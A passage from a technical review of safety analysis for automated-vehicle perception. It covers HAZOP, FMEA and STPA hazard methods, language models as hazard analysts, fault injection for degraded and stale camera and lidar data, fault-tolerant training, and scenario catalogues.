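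In *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (2023), Zendel, Huemer and colleagues extended the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to lidar. They separated the lidar's laser emitter from other light sources and added two parameters for the step that combines individual distance measurements into one picture. Five experts produced 136 lidar entries and linked each to an existing entry for stereo cameras. Some conditions may impair both sensors. A very dark object, for instance, shows the camera neither texture nor shading, and it may also return too little of the laser pulse for the lidar to register.

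The team then searched A2D2, a driving dataset from Audi, for such cases. Image classifiers checked about 41,000 frames for three camera problems and flagged 3,455, and people checked the lidar data for each flagged frame.

| Camera problem | Flagged frames | False alarms | Lidar unaffected | Low degradation | High degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 2,691 | 1 | 2,462 | 224 | 4 |
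| Particles | 639 | 16 | 197 | 245 | 181 |
| Underexposure | 125 | 31 | 42 | 38 | 14 |
| Total | 3,455 | 48 | 2,701 | 507 | 199 |

Lidar is a good backup against overexposure, at least in this dataset, where the cause was usually a bright sky that a lidar wouldn't measure anyway. It is a weaker backup against particles, which in many of these frames are spray behind cars on wet motorways. The lidar data is worse in 426 of the 623 genuine particle cases (68%), and in 29% it is much worse, with parts of the road and other vehicles missing.

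Safety calculations for a pair of redundant sensors often multiply their failure rates, which is correct only if the failures are independent. Suppose a camera and a lidar each give poor data for one minute in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both will give poor data at once for one minute in a million. If the lidar also gives poor data during 29% of the camera's bad minutes, this happens for one minute in about 3,400, nearly 300 times as often. A team that wants a backup in spray should look for a sensor that doesn't rely on light, such as radar.

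The 29% figure is not suitable for use in a safety case. Many of the spray frames probably come from the same few drives. The team checked the lidar only where the camera had a problem, so there is no rate for ordinary frames to compare with. A2D2's publishers had also filtered the lidar data before releasing it, and the dataset contains only well-lit daytime scenes.

Zendel and colleagues also tested some entries in a laboratory, with a low-cost lidar about 2.5 metres from each object. An empty acrylic stand was practically invisible. The few points the lidar recorded in that direction were off by 1.85 metres on average, and some were on the wall behind. The list includes bright light as a hazard, but strong infrared lamps had no noticeable effect when they lit up the target. Gaps appeared only when the lamps shone straight at the sensor. Entries in a HAZOP list are hypotheses, and some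 turn out to be wrong or to apply more narrowly.

### Starting from broken parts or unsafe commands

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the parts of a system, the ways each part can fail, and how each failure affects the rest of the system. They commonly score every failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then use the scores to decide which failures to address first. For a stale feed, the part is the frame buffer, the failure is that it stops updating, and the effect is a repeated image. This failure would score high for difficulty of detection because each repeated image looks valid.

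Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works well for finding conditions that arise in the sensor or in data delivery. The list of camera failures in the first section, from dead pixels to ice, came from an FMEA. The method is poor at finding conditions such as low sun or wet asphalt, because they occur without any part failing.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from commands. Nancy Leveson, who developed it, argued that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions between parts that each work as designed, as Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, explain. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback. For each command, they consider four ways in which it could be unsafe:

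- The controller doesn't give the command when the situation requires it.
- The controller gives the command when it causes harm.
- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The command stops too soon or lasts too long.

In the last step, analysts trace the control loop to explain each unsafe command. They consider why a controller might issue it and why a correct command might not take effect. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that many of the explanations involve flaws in the controller's process model, its internal picture of what it controls.

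For the command "brake", the first item on the list is that the car doesn't brake although a pedestrian is in the road. The software places the pedestrian on the kerb, perhaps because its newest image is half a second old. Dirt on the lens or low sun would also explain the missing command, so STPA covers faults and difficult scenes in one analysis. This could be useful to companies that split their safety work between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The method also covers people. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists a driver who doesn't take back control after the car has left its operational design domain (ODD).

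For this purpose, STPA's drawback is that it leads analysts to ask why the picture might be wrong but largely leaves them to find the answer. An engineer who has dealt with stalled buffers will name one as a cause. In a HAZOP that includes frame delivery among its parameters, every analyst sees the word "late", including those who have never encountered a stalled buffer.

### Deriving triggering conditions from an ontology

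ISO 21448 requires developers to identify triggering conditions, which expose a weakness in a system even though no part has failed. In *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency*, Xing, Jia and colleagues (2022) derive these conditions from two ontologies, which are structured vocabularies of things, their properties and their relationships. One ontology describes things in the environment, such as pedestrians, leaves and rain. The other describes the stages of perception, from the arrival of the signal to the recognition of an object. The analyst pairs each property of each thing with each stage, assumes the property has its worst plausible value and asks what would go wrong.

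The researchers tried this on their own vehicle, a self-driving road sweeper with one camera and two lidars. They derived 87 triggering conditions from seven sources (pedestrians, movable obstacles, roadside structures, leaves, litter, light and rain) and staged 20 of the conditions on a campus road. Fifteen made the sweeper behave in unintended ways, and eight of those led to risky behaviour.

Two of the risky conditions affected the sensors themselves. Water droplets on the lidar's cover caused the sweeper to come so close to an obstacle that the safety driver had to step in. When fallen leaves covered part of the camera, the sweeper stopped recognising pedestrians but kept driving normally, because it had no effective way to check whether its sensors were working. The ODD standards have no ready-made attribute for either condition, but the ontology produced both because it includes small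 objects that can settle on a sensor.

Five of the 20 conditions had no effect. One of these was a carton of poorly reflecting material, even though low reflectivity had the strongest rating in the analysis for weakening the lidar's signal. The team picked the 20 as typical examples, so the success rate of 15 in 20 can't be generalized to all 87 conditions. A different vehicle might have passed more or fewer of the tests.

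A simpler approach is to reuse existing lists. In *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023) take their conditions from an annex of ISO 21448 and the British ODD taxonomy. They start with a robot driving along a dry road in clear weather towards a stationary object. They then add one condition at a time, so that they can trace any problem to its cause, and discuss the effect with specialists.

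A condition can be dangerous if it reduces how far the robot can detect obstacles or increases the distance it needs to stop. At 50 km/h, with a response time of one second, the robot needs about 15 metres to react and 25 metres to brake, or 40 metres in all. Heavy snow is a triggering condition if it cuts the range of the lidars to less than that. Heavy rain affects braking. If a slippery surface halved the deceleration, the robot would need about 65 metres to stop. Snow and rain could also occur along with other conditions that each seem harmless, but adding conditions one at a time doesn't test these combinations.

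Once a team has identified a triggering condition, it can use that condition to change the training data. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) gives the example of a car passing parked vehicles that can't predict what a hidden pedestrian will do. The analysts trace this to a specification that never mentioned hidden areas, and they name a pedestrian in such an area as the triggering condition. One remedy they suggest is adding such scenes to the training data, possibly with labels for the hidden areas.

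### Dependence on the analysts and their model

The results of all these methods depend on who carries them out. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, expects five experienced engineers to draw five different fault trees (diagrams that trace an accident back to its causes) for the same system. He considers this disagreement legitimate because the engineers have seen different systems fail. *CV-HAZOP* makes good use of such differences by keeping a pair if even one contributor offers a reading of it, but this rule can't recover a deviation that every contributor overlooked.

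The model of the system matters at least as much, because analysts can apply guide words only to the parameters it includes. The original camera model had no parameter for joining laser measurements, so applying the 17 guide words to it, however carefully, would not have produced the lidar errors that arise when measurements are joined. Xing's method begins with things in the environment, so it finds leaves on the camera but cannot find a stalled buffer. Analysts are less likely to ask about delays if an STPA diagram joins "camera" and "software" with a single arrow than if it also shows the buffer, the driver program and the clock.

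Recorded data can reveal some of these omissions. In the method of Adee and colleagues, experts draw a network of the conditions that they believe make a lidar miss objects, and the researchers estimate the strength of each link from training data. A statistical test then identifies scenes in the test data that fit the network badly. Experts examine those scenes for a condition they had overlooked, such as dense traffic, add it to the network and run the test again. If fewer scenes now fit badly, they have reason to keep the addition. Some scenes fit badly only because of labelling mistakes or chance. The method is a useful check on experts, but it can find only conditions that appear in the recordings. A team that had deleted all of its frozen frames could not use it to discover that frames can freeze.

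### Language models as analysts

Filling in hundreds of rows is slow, and researchers have begun to use language models for it. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes a workflow that writes about 200 HAZOP rows for a chemical process in 20 minutes. At that speed, 947 entries would take about an hour and a half instead of a year. But few companies publish their HAZOP results, so the researchers had little to compare the rows with and relied on expert opinion.

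In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave the same plant diagram to four models, including GPT-4o and a version of Gemini, and compared the resulting worksheets with an expert's. The wording was close to the expert's, with similarity scores above 86% for every model, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. The model that wrote the most scenarios produced about 34 per worksheet, so even if 37% were valid, only about 13 would be usable.

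Models newer than GPT-4o have trouble too. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built a benchmark from 3,000 hazard analyses by certified car safety engineers and tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 of them. All the cases involve the same malfunction, a car producing drive force when it shouldn't, but the road, weather and traffic vary. Given three worked examples, every model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk, but none scored above 0.20 for explaining how the malfunction leads to an accident in the given scene.

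The models typically left out bends, slippery surfaces, poor visibility and surrounding traffic, which are the foreseeable conditions such a list is meant to include. The comparison may be a little unfair to the models, though. In one published example, the expert's answer mentions a downhill road, but the printed scenario doesn't mention a slope, so the expert may have had information that the model wasn't given.

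Wu and colleagues also asked the models to rate the risk, which a team would use to decide where to focus its effort. The best model scored 0.261, where 1 is perfect agreement with the experts across all risk classes. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the share of safety-relevant cases that they wrongly dismissed as needing no special safety measures, from 14.9% to 41.0%. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review, describes a similar pattern in FMEA, where language models suggest useful failure modes but score them inconsistently.

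Studies of STPA disagree more. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell et al., 2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out analyses on their own and found that neither applied systems thinking or built on its earlier answers. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim et al., 2025) reports high accuracy when models complete individual tasks, checked against STPA models that engineers and researchers had built. In an earlier case study of automatic emergency braking, *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao et al., 2023) found ChatGPT inadequate without human help. A plausible reading is that language models do reasonably well when someone else structures the analysis and badly when they have to structure it themselves. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*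 likewise warns against simply asking for a list, because the answers are often inconsistently structured and hard to trace.

Ordinary software can supply part of that structure. The tool by Tetteh and colleagues creates an empty slot for each of the four ways each command can be unsafe. The language model must fill every slot with either an unsafe command or a reason why none applies, so it can't skip a category such as "too late". Models from five vendors produced between 45 and 183 unsafe commands per system this way. But the language model also writes the description of controllers and commands that the software uses to create the slots. If that description omits a command, the software creates no slots for it, and the finished table still looks complete.

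Another option is to test the suggestions in a simulator. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), AI agents write scenarios, and a scenario counts as a triggering condition only if running it makes the system violate a safety constraint. This would weed out many of the invalid scenarios that Lee's team found. The scenarios are layouts of objects, which suit conditions such as clutter or a narrow passage. A layout can't represent a late frame, so the agents could test one only if someone had built delays into the simulator.

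An AI draft can contain mistakes, and Siddique argues that it also makes the engineers who review it worse at finding hazards. He says they adopt its definition of a hazard, check its entries instead of looking for missing ones, and doubt any hazard they find that isn't in the draft. Managers may then cut the time for the whole analysis because the draft took only minutes. Siddique estimates that reviewers spend 60% to 70% of their effort on checking, but his paper is theoretical and he hasn't measured the effect.

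Suppose an engineer working alone would find 60% of the relevant conditions and a language model 50%, and that what one finds is independent of what the other finds. If they work separately and merge their lists, they miss 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the conditions and find 80%. If starting from the model's draft lowers the engineer's own rate from 60% to 30%, the two together find 65%. If that rate falls below 20%, they find less together than the engineer would have found alone. Siddique therefore favours having people write their own list before they see the model's, and then use the model to look for gaps.

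The calculation assumes independence, which is probably too optimistic here for much the same reason as with cameras and lidars. Language models learn from published text, including published hazard analyses. If those analyses cover fog in detail but late frames only briefly, the model is likely to overlook the same conditions as the engineers who wrote them, and merging the two lists will add less than calculated.

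## What do degraded sensors and stale feeds do to trained models?

Once a fault is on the list, a team can test a model against it without waiting for it to happen. In fault injection, engineers alter the input to imitate the fault, for example by drawing a crack across a recorded image or holding back a frame, and measure how much worse the model performs. These tests don't measure how often the fault occurs.

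### Camera faults

In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Andrea Ceccarelli and Francesco Secci went through a vehicle camera part by part and listed 26 ways it can fail.

| Part | Faults |
|---|---|
| Lens | Wrong brightness, blur, broken lens, broken vibration reduction, dirt, flare, raindrops |
| Lens and camera body | Condensation, heat, sand, ice, water, salt water, wind |
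| Camera body | Electrical overload |
| Colour filter | Missing or broken filter |
| Image sensor | Banding (stripes), bright lines, dead pixels, dust spots |
| Image processor | No output, unassembled colour, or missing correction of colour fringes, lens distortion, noise or sharpness |

Some of these are easy to overlook. The bright lines, for instance, come from lidar, whose laser can damage a camera's image sensor.

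Ceccarelli and Secci excluded faults that produce no image or no particular visual effect, and turned most of the others into 130 variants of different types and strengths. They applied each variant to about 500 street images from KITTI and ran six object detectors on the altered images. They measured average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more cars with fewer false alarms. A car counts as found only if the predicted box overlaps the true one by at least 70%. On clean images, all six detectors scored between 86% and 90%.

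Five hundred dead pixels lowered the worst-affected detector's score by only four points. Dirt also had a mild effect on average, although the worst pattern brought one detector down to 74%. Raindrops had a larger effect. The four detectors that use a single camera averaged 67% to 74%, and the worst case was 21%. Colour fringing, at the milder of two levels, reduced those four to between 23% and 56%, and removing the colour information reduced them to below 10%. People easily recognise cars in black-and-white photographs, so engineers who rank faults by how bad the picture looks to them would get the order wrong.

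Ceccarelli and Secci also injected 17 of the variants into a driving simulator to test their effect on driving, which detection scores don't measure. At each step, the driving model received one front-camera image and the car's speed and predicted the next five points on the car's path. They ran 150 drives with clean images and 150 with each fault, 2,700 in all, and altered every frame in the faulty drives.

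The clean drives ended in four collisions. A single dead pixel raised the number to five, and banding raised it to six. Blur, noise, condensation, a broken lens and a black image did the most harm. Most collisions happened in turns, because the model could often still detect a vehicle straight ahead when the image was too poor for it to work out a curve. Some drives with a black image counted as successes, since a car on a straight, empty road can reach its destination without a usable image.

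The driving model had trained on images with blur, noise, missing pixels and altered colours. Blur and noise were still among the worst faults, possibly because the injected versions were stronger than those in training. A team that considers blur covered because its training data includes some blurred images may have covered only mild blur.

### Missing lidar data

A lidar can lose part of its field of view when something blocks it, or some of its laser beams when components fail. It can also miss individual objects. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) shows a recording from a rainy day in which a white car appears normally in the lidar data while the black car next to it has almost no points. The researchers collected such cases from real vehicles and wrote software that reproduces them in two public driving datasets, including nuScenes.

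They compared CenterPoint, a detector that uses only lidar, with detectors that combine lidar and cameras (sensor fusion). TransFusion was the best of these overall. The scores are mean average precision (mAP) out of 100, averaged over all object types.

| Condition | CenterPoint (lidar only) | TransFusion (lidar and cameras) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 56.8 | 66.9 |
| Lidar sees 180° instead of 360° | 23.5 | 29.3 |
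| Lidar sees 120° | 15.6 | 20.3 |
| Each object has a 50% chance of losing its lidar points | 28.4 | 34.6 |
| No lidar data | 0 | 0 |
| Mud on the camera lenses | Not applicable | 65.5 |

When the lidar's view shrank to 180°, TransFusion lost 56% of its score, nearly as much as the detector that had no cameras. Its cameras still covered the full circle in the lidar tests and should have made up for much of the loss. With no lidar data at all, TransFusion detected no objects.

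Mud on the cameras hardly affected TransFusion, because adding cameras had improved the model only slightly. A high robustness score for one sensor can mean that the model barely uses that sensor.

A dropped sweep, the loss of one full turn of the laser, is harder to classify because it can be a timing fault as well as missing data. Detectors for nuScenes commonly merge the latest ten sweeps into one dense picture, as *SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) does. At 20 sweeps a second, these cover half a second. Losing one sweep removes only about a tenth of the points, but if the newest sweep is missing, all the remaining points are older. The software corrects old points for the car's own movement, but not for a crossing cyclist's.

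### Five timing faults

The age of an input is the time between its capture and its use by the model. Every input has some age because transmission and processing take time, and engineers allow for a normal amount. Each of the five timing faults changes the age in a different way.

| Fault | What happens | Effect on age |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Frames arrive after a longer delay than the design allows | Higher by the extra delay |
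| Frozen | The same frame keeps arriving | Grows by one second every second |
| Dropped | A frame never arrives | Grows until the next frame arrives |
| Out of order | An older frame arrives after a newer one | Jumps up, then falls back |
| Misaligned | The software combines frames from two sensors as if they were simultaneous | May be normal for one sensor but not for the other |

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and its camera feed is half a second old. A stationary obstacle that appears 45 metres ahead in the image is really 35 metres ahead, because the car has covered 10 metres since the capture. If the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 40 metres to stop. It would stop 5 metres short of the obstacle if the image were current, but instead it hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second (25 km/h).

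The error depends on relative speed. A vehicle ahead that is also travelling at 20 metres per second is still at the same distance half a second later, so the stale image places it correctly. An oncoming vehicle at that speed is 20 metres closer than it appears. A team that tests delays mainly by following other traffic could therefore conclude that delays do little harm.

### Which checks can reveal a stale frame

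A stale frame looks normal on its own, so a program that inspects one frame at a time cannot find it. The same is true of detectors of unusual input that compare single images with the training data, because a stale image resembles that data as closely as a fresh one does.

Detecting a stale frame requires information from outside the frame, such as a timestamp. But Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, point out that the timestamp is only the sensor's estimate of the capture time. Fusion software typically pairs camera and lidar frames whose timestamps differ by less than a set tolerance. Even with a tolerance of 50 milliseconds, it would pair an image with a lidar sweep captured half a second earlier if the sweep's timestamp were half a second too late.

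A sequence counter, which gives each frame the next number, reveals other faults. If the numbers run 41, 42, 44, a frame is missing. If they run 42, 42, 42, the feed has frozen, and if 43 comes before 42, the frames are out of order. Frames that arrive late are still numbered correctly, so the counter doesn't reveal the delay. Capture timestamps do, if the clocks in the sensor and the computer agree. Neither check works if a stalled component puts new numbers and times on an old image.

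The remaining option is to compare the content with the car's own motion. If wheel speed is 20 metres per second and the picture doesn't change, the feed has frozen. A steady delay is harder to catch this way. On a straight road at constant speed, images half a second old show the same rate of movement as fresh ones, so the delay becomes visible only when the car brakes or turns and the picture changes late. A frozen feed is also hard to spot when the car is parked, because a healthy feed barely changes either. In that case, two frames that match in every pixel are almost certainly a repeated frame, since ordinary camera noise almost always makes separate exposures differ.

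Shahriar and colleagues studied deliberate delays, but an accidental delay of the same length gives the model the same input. They recommend several of these checks and also tested a learned one, which compares camera and lidar content over three consecutive pairs of frames. Given one normal and one misaligned sequence, it assigned the misaligned one a higher anomaly score 97% of the time on KITTI and 99% on nuScenes when the timing error was steady. With irregular errors, the figures fell to 92% and 88%. That may be too low for a primary alarm, because a car that makes ten comparisons a second makes 36,000 an hour, and even a 1% false alarm rate would give 360 false alarms an hour.

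### What frozen and late frames do to detectors

The 2022 fusion benchmark also tested frozen feeds by replacing between 10% and 90% of the frames with the previous frame. The score fell roughly in proportion to the share replaced, and the researchers kept 50% as the standard test. On nuScenes, TransFusion's score fell from 66.9 to 33.4 with half of its lidar frames frozen, but only to 65.9 with half of its camera frames frozen. DETR3D, which uses only cameras, fell from 34.9 to 17.3.

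A linear loss sounds like gentle degradation, but a model that fails completely on every frozen frame would produce one too. If a share q of the frames is frozen, the overall score is approximately

score ≈ (1 − q) · (score on fresh frames) + q · (score on frozen frames)

For TransFusion, q is 0.5 and the score on fresh frames is 66.9, so an overall score of 33.4 implies a score of about zero on the frozen frames. This estimate is approximate because mAP is not a plain average over frames, but it suggests that the model got almost nothing right when its lidar froze.

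The share of frozen frames is also a poor measure of danger on the road. The loss grew roughly linearly with that share, whether the frozen frames were scattered or consecutive. But in a 20-second scene, scattered repeats cause only brief delays, while a single ten-second freeze would leave a car moving at 20 metres per second to drive 200 metres on one old frame. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* mentions rare cases in which one sensor's data stuck for over a minute. Researchers still use the frozen-frame test on newer models, including *MambaFusion* (2025), which did particularly well.

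Shahriar and colleagues delayed frames instead of repeating them. On KITTI, a one-frame lidar delay cut the score of the fusion detector MVX-Net from 84.1 to 9.7 for cars and from 87.6 to 34.2 for pedestrians. Delaying the camera made almost no difference. On nuScenes, a one-frame lidar delay cut the car score of BEVFusion, a more advanced detector, from 88.8 to 30.5. Delaying both sensors by one frame cut that score to 9.6.

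These drops probably overstate how many cars the detectors overlooked. KITTI's lidar makes about ten sweeps a second, so a delay of one frame is about 100 milliseconds, in which the car carrying the lidar moves one metre at 36 km/h. If the predicted box for a four-metre parked car is shifted one metre along the car's length, the predicted and true boxes share three of the five metres they cover together, an overlap of 60%. KITTI's usual rule for cars requires 70%, so the car counts as missed although the detector found it. The frames in nuScenes may be further apart, since its annotators labelled only two a second.

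Stale lidar data can cause crashes. In a simulator, a car running the open-source driving system Autoware on such data missed an oncoming truck at a junction and hit it head-on. In another run, it braked hard for a vehicle that had already passed.

Tracking, which follows each object from frame to frame, can score well even when its sensor data is late. On KITTI, tracking accuracy fell by only 1.4% when camera and lidar were both five frames late, but by 60.5% when the delays varied at random. Two streams with the same delay still match, so the tracks stay intact, but they show where objects were about half a second earlier.

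### Training with simulated failures

If injected faults reveal a weakness, the obvious remedy is to train on those faults. In *BEVFusion*, Liang, Xie and colleagues (2022) did this with a detector whose camera branch doesn't need lidar input. (Another team published a different model under the same name at about the same time.) In half of the training frames, they gave each object a 50% chance of losing all its lidar points. They then tested versions of the detector with three different lidar components on data with the same kind of fault.

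| Lidar component | Lidar only, ordinary training | BEVFusion, ordinary training | BEVFusion, fault training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 12.7 | 34.3 | 41.6 |
| CenterPoint | 31.3 | 40.2 | 54.0 |
| TransFusion-L | 34.6 | 40.8 | 50.3 |

The paper's headline gains of 15.7 to 28.9 points compare the last column with the first, so they combine the benefits of adding cameras and fault training. Fault training alone added 7.3 to 13.8 points. But the original TransFusion, with cameras, fell from 38.1 to 37.2 on this test after fault training.

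Those results are four years old, but many recent detectors still have the same weakness. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) compares ordinary fusion models with models designed to tolerate the loss of a sensor. After ordinary training, both models named BEVFusion scored zero without lidar, so an independent camera branch is not enough by itself. The table gives mAP on nuScenes for some of the models, including MIT's BEVFusion.

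| Model | Clean | No lidar | Lidar reduced to 4 beams | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFusion | 70.9 | 0.0 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| BEVFusion (MIT) | 66.9 | 0.0 | 41.2 | 56.2 |
| The same, with sensors randomly removed in training | 56.1 | 12.1 | 18.1 | 44.1 |
| The same, with Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 32.8 | 46.9 | 63.6 |
| MEFormer | 70.5 | 41.0 | 54.3 | 62.1 |

Simply removing a sensor from half of the training samples made BEVFusion worse at almost everything, including driving without cameras. Zhang and colleagues' Grace-BEV removes sensors just as often, but it first trains a camera-only path and then trains the part that sets how much weight each path gets. Without lidar it scores 32.8, which is as much as the team could reasonably expect, since the camera-only path alone scores 32.6. *MambaFusion* (2026), a different model from its 2025 namesake, keeps 67% of its mAP after losing lidar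 and 85% after losing its cameras.

The mix of faults in training also matters. Zhang and colleagues kept the share of training samples with a missing sensor at half and varied which sensor was missing. A model trained with lidar always present scored 5.2 when tested without it. The score rose to 22.1 when 10% of training samples lacked lidar and to 32.8 when 25% did. For this model, extensive training on a related fault left the loss of lidar almost as damaging as it had been without that training.

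Degraded sensors cause different problems from sensors that stop working. In *Repair Before You Fuse*, Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026) left a trained detector unchanged and added small modules that correct its internal camera and lidar signals. They tested it on 20 kinds of corruption at five strengths. The detector's average score for cars rose modestly, from 73.7 to 77.0, but the gains varied widely. Many of the corruptions had hardly affected the detector to begin with, but simulated snow had cut its score from 85.9 to 34.6, and the modules raised it to 54.7. Heavier snow remains unsolved. At the highest strength that Zhang and colleagues simulated, BEVFusion scored 0.5 and Grace-BEV only 2.5, presumably because snow degrades both sensors, leaving no good one to rely on.

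Training for missing sensors gives little protection against timing faults. A model can learn to ignore the empty input from a missing sensor, but the data from a misaligned sensor looks plausible even though it shows the wrong moment. Essl and colleagues trained a version of BEVFusion on a mixture of lidar-only, camera-only and combined inputs. This raised its mean average precision (mAP) from 1 to 20 with only cameras and from 56 to 64 with only lidar. They then misaligned the two sensors in time. At the most severe of three levels, the original model kept 66% of its normal overall detection score, while the retrained model and UniBEV, another design for missing sensors, each kept 68% of theirs.

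*SARFusion* (2026) observes that many robust fusion methods concentrate on predefined corruptions. A fault that isn't on the predefined list will probably be missing from both the training data and the robustness test.

### When the model itself causes the delay

A slow model acts on stale input even when its sensors work properly, because the scene changes while it computes. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a simulator experiment with fixed added delays. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the car completed 92% to 100% of its routes. At 200 milliseconds, it completed at most 8%, and at least 83% of the runs ended in collisions.

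Other systems tolerate delay much better. In *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026), running the driving model 20 times a second instead of once a second improved its driving score by only 20%. This may be because some models plan a path several seconds long, which the car can follow while it waits for the next plan. A delay limit that is safe for one system may therefore not be safe for another.

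Delay has to be measured over the whole chain from camera to plan. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) used a deadline of 1.2 seconds for its tests on a real vehicle. The DriveVA model met that deadline if only its own computing time counted. But the median time from the newest camera frame to the finished plan was 1.5 seconds, and all 622 plans missed the deadline. A car travelling at 20 metres per second would cover 30 metres in 1.5 seconds.

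General-purpose AI models are slower still. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested four of them at driving a Toyota Corolla at low speed around a 127-metre course of traffic cones, with a human ready to brake. The car could keep moving while a model decided what to do. GPT-6 Astra, the only model to finish, typically took 4.9 seconds to send a command, and by then the car had moved about four metres since the last image the model received. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 45% of the course on its best attempt, which ended after it sent a steering command based on an image 20 seconds old.

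An early version of the test hid this delay. Each model planned a path from the image it received, but the car kept moving and had passed the start of the path by the time the plan was ready. In one run the car moved 2.4 metres, and the software rejected a valid turn because the car's position no longer matched the start of the path. Ramabadran and colleagues changed the system so that every response includes a timestamp and the image's age.

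Giving a model the age of its input doesn't guarantee that it will use that information. After one failed attempt, Grok 4.6 wrote that it should replace each command several seconds before it expired, but on the next attempt each later command arrived after the previous one had expired. Each model had only one session of up to three attempts, so the ranking could easily change with more trials.

### Stale tables in deployed prediction systems

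Prediction systems outside vehicles can receive stale input too, often from a table that has stopped updating. Suppose a delivery company predicts journey times from a table of current road speeds, and the update job fails at 6 a.m. The table still has a speed for every road, in the right format and within the normal range. At 8:30, in rush-hour traffic, the model still uses the empty-road speeds from 6 a.m. and predicts 15 minutes for a journey that takes 30. Late that night the old speeds are roughly right again, so the average error for the day is smaller than the error at 8:30 and makes the failure look less serious.

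As with a frozen camera image, checking each value would not reveal the fault, but checking when the table last changed would reveal it immediately. The training data is also unlikely to contain the fault, because teams normally build that data from complete historical records, in which every speed matches its time.

In Google's public guide to machine learning practice, Martin Zinkevich describes a table used by the Google Play app store that had gone six months without an update. Refreshing it raised the app install rate by 2%, though the guide gives the case only a sentence and doesn't say how Google measured the gain. Zinkevich explains that such failures can stay hidden because a system that keeps learning adjusts to the stale table, so its performance declines gradually. Checking when the table was last updated could have revealed the fault much sooner.

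### How closely injected faults resemble real ones

Most of the scores above come from simulated faults, and a simulation can introduce other problems. When Ceccarelli and Secci simulated a camera that fails to assemble its colours, their method also doubled the image's height and width. Several detectors then scored zero or couldn't run, partly because of the image's size and not only its colours.

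Dirt is also difficult to imitate, because a speck on the outside of a lens is too close to be in focus. It appears as a soft blotch, while a picture of dirt pasted over an image can have sharp edges. For the 2022 fusion benchmark, researchers sprayed mud on transparent film, placed the film over a real lens and photographed a white background. They then cut out the mud and laid it over the driving images. This should give realistic shapes and edges, but it can't reproduce glare, which depends on the lights in each scene.

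Real faults can also occur together, as when spray degraded both camera and lidar in the Audi recordings, but the 2022 software applies only one fault at a time. Zhang and colleagues degrade both sensors in their fog, rain and snow tests, but they note that the weather is simulated.

The direct way to validate an injected fault would be to drive the same route with a clean lens and a dirty one, add simulated dirt to the clean recording, and check whether the model makes the same mistakes on both dirty versions. The benchmarks above rely mainly on visual or physical resemblance instead, which is risky because physical trials don't always confirm an expected hazard. Bright infrared lamps were on Zendel's list of lidar hazards, but in the laboratory they had no noticeable effect until they shone straight at the sensor. Fallen leaves did stop the road sweeper tested by Xing and colleagues from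 recognising pedestrians.

Even "clean" recordings need to be checked for timing faults. A spinning lidar that makes ten turns a second captures the first and last objects in a sweep 100 milliseconds apart, yet the whole sweep may carry one timestamp. *CATS-V2V* (2025), a set of real recordings from pairs of vehicles, measured how well objects in the lidar data lined up with the same objects in the camera images. The average overlap was 37% when frames were matched by timestamp alone and 46% when each object was matched by its own capture time. A benchmark that adds a 100-millisecond delay to such recordings is therefore adding it to an existing misalignment.

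## What do scenario catalogues contain, and how is their coverage measured?

A camera image that is half a second old may do no harm on an empty road but cause a crash when another car cuts in, so engineers need to test such faults in different traffic situations. Scenario catalogues supply these situations. Each catalogue is an organised collection of situations that an automated car may meet, described precisely enough to recreate in a simulator or on a test track. The alternative is to drive on public roads until the statistics are convincing. In *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, de Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025) estimate that this would take billions of kilometres.

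### One cut-in at three levels of detail

Engineers describe a scenario at three levels. A functional scenario is a description in words. A logical scenario turns the description into parameters and gives each one a range. A concrete scenario picks one value from each range, so a simulator can run it.

| Level | The same cut-in |
|---|---|
| Functional | On a motorway, a slower car moves from the next lane into the automated car's lane, just ahead of it |
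| Logical | Automated car's speed: 80 to 130 km/h. Other car slower by 0 to 60 km/h. Gap: 5 to 60 metres |
| Concrete | Automated car: 100 km/h. Other car: 70 km/h. Gap: 10 metres |

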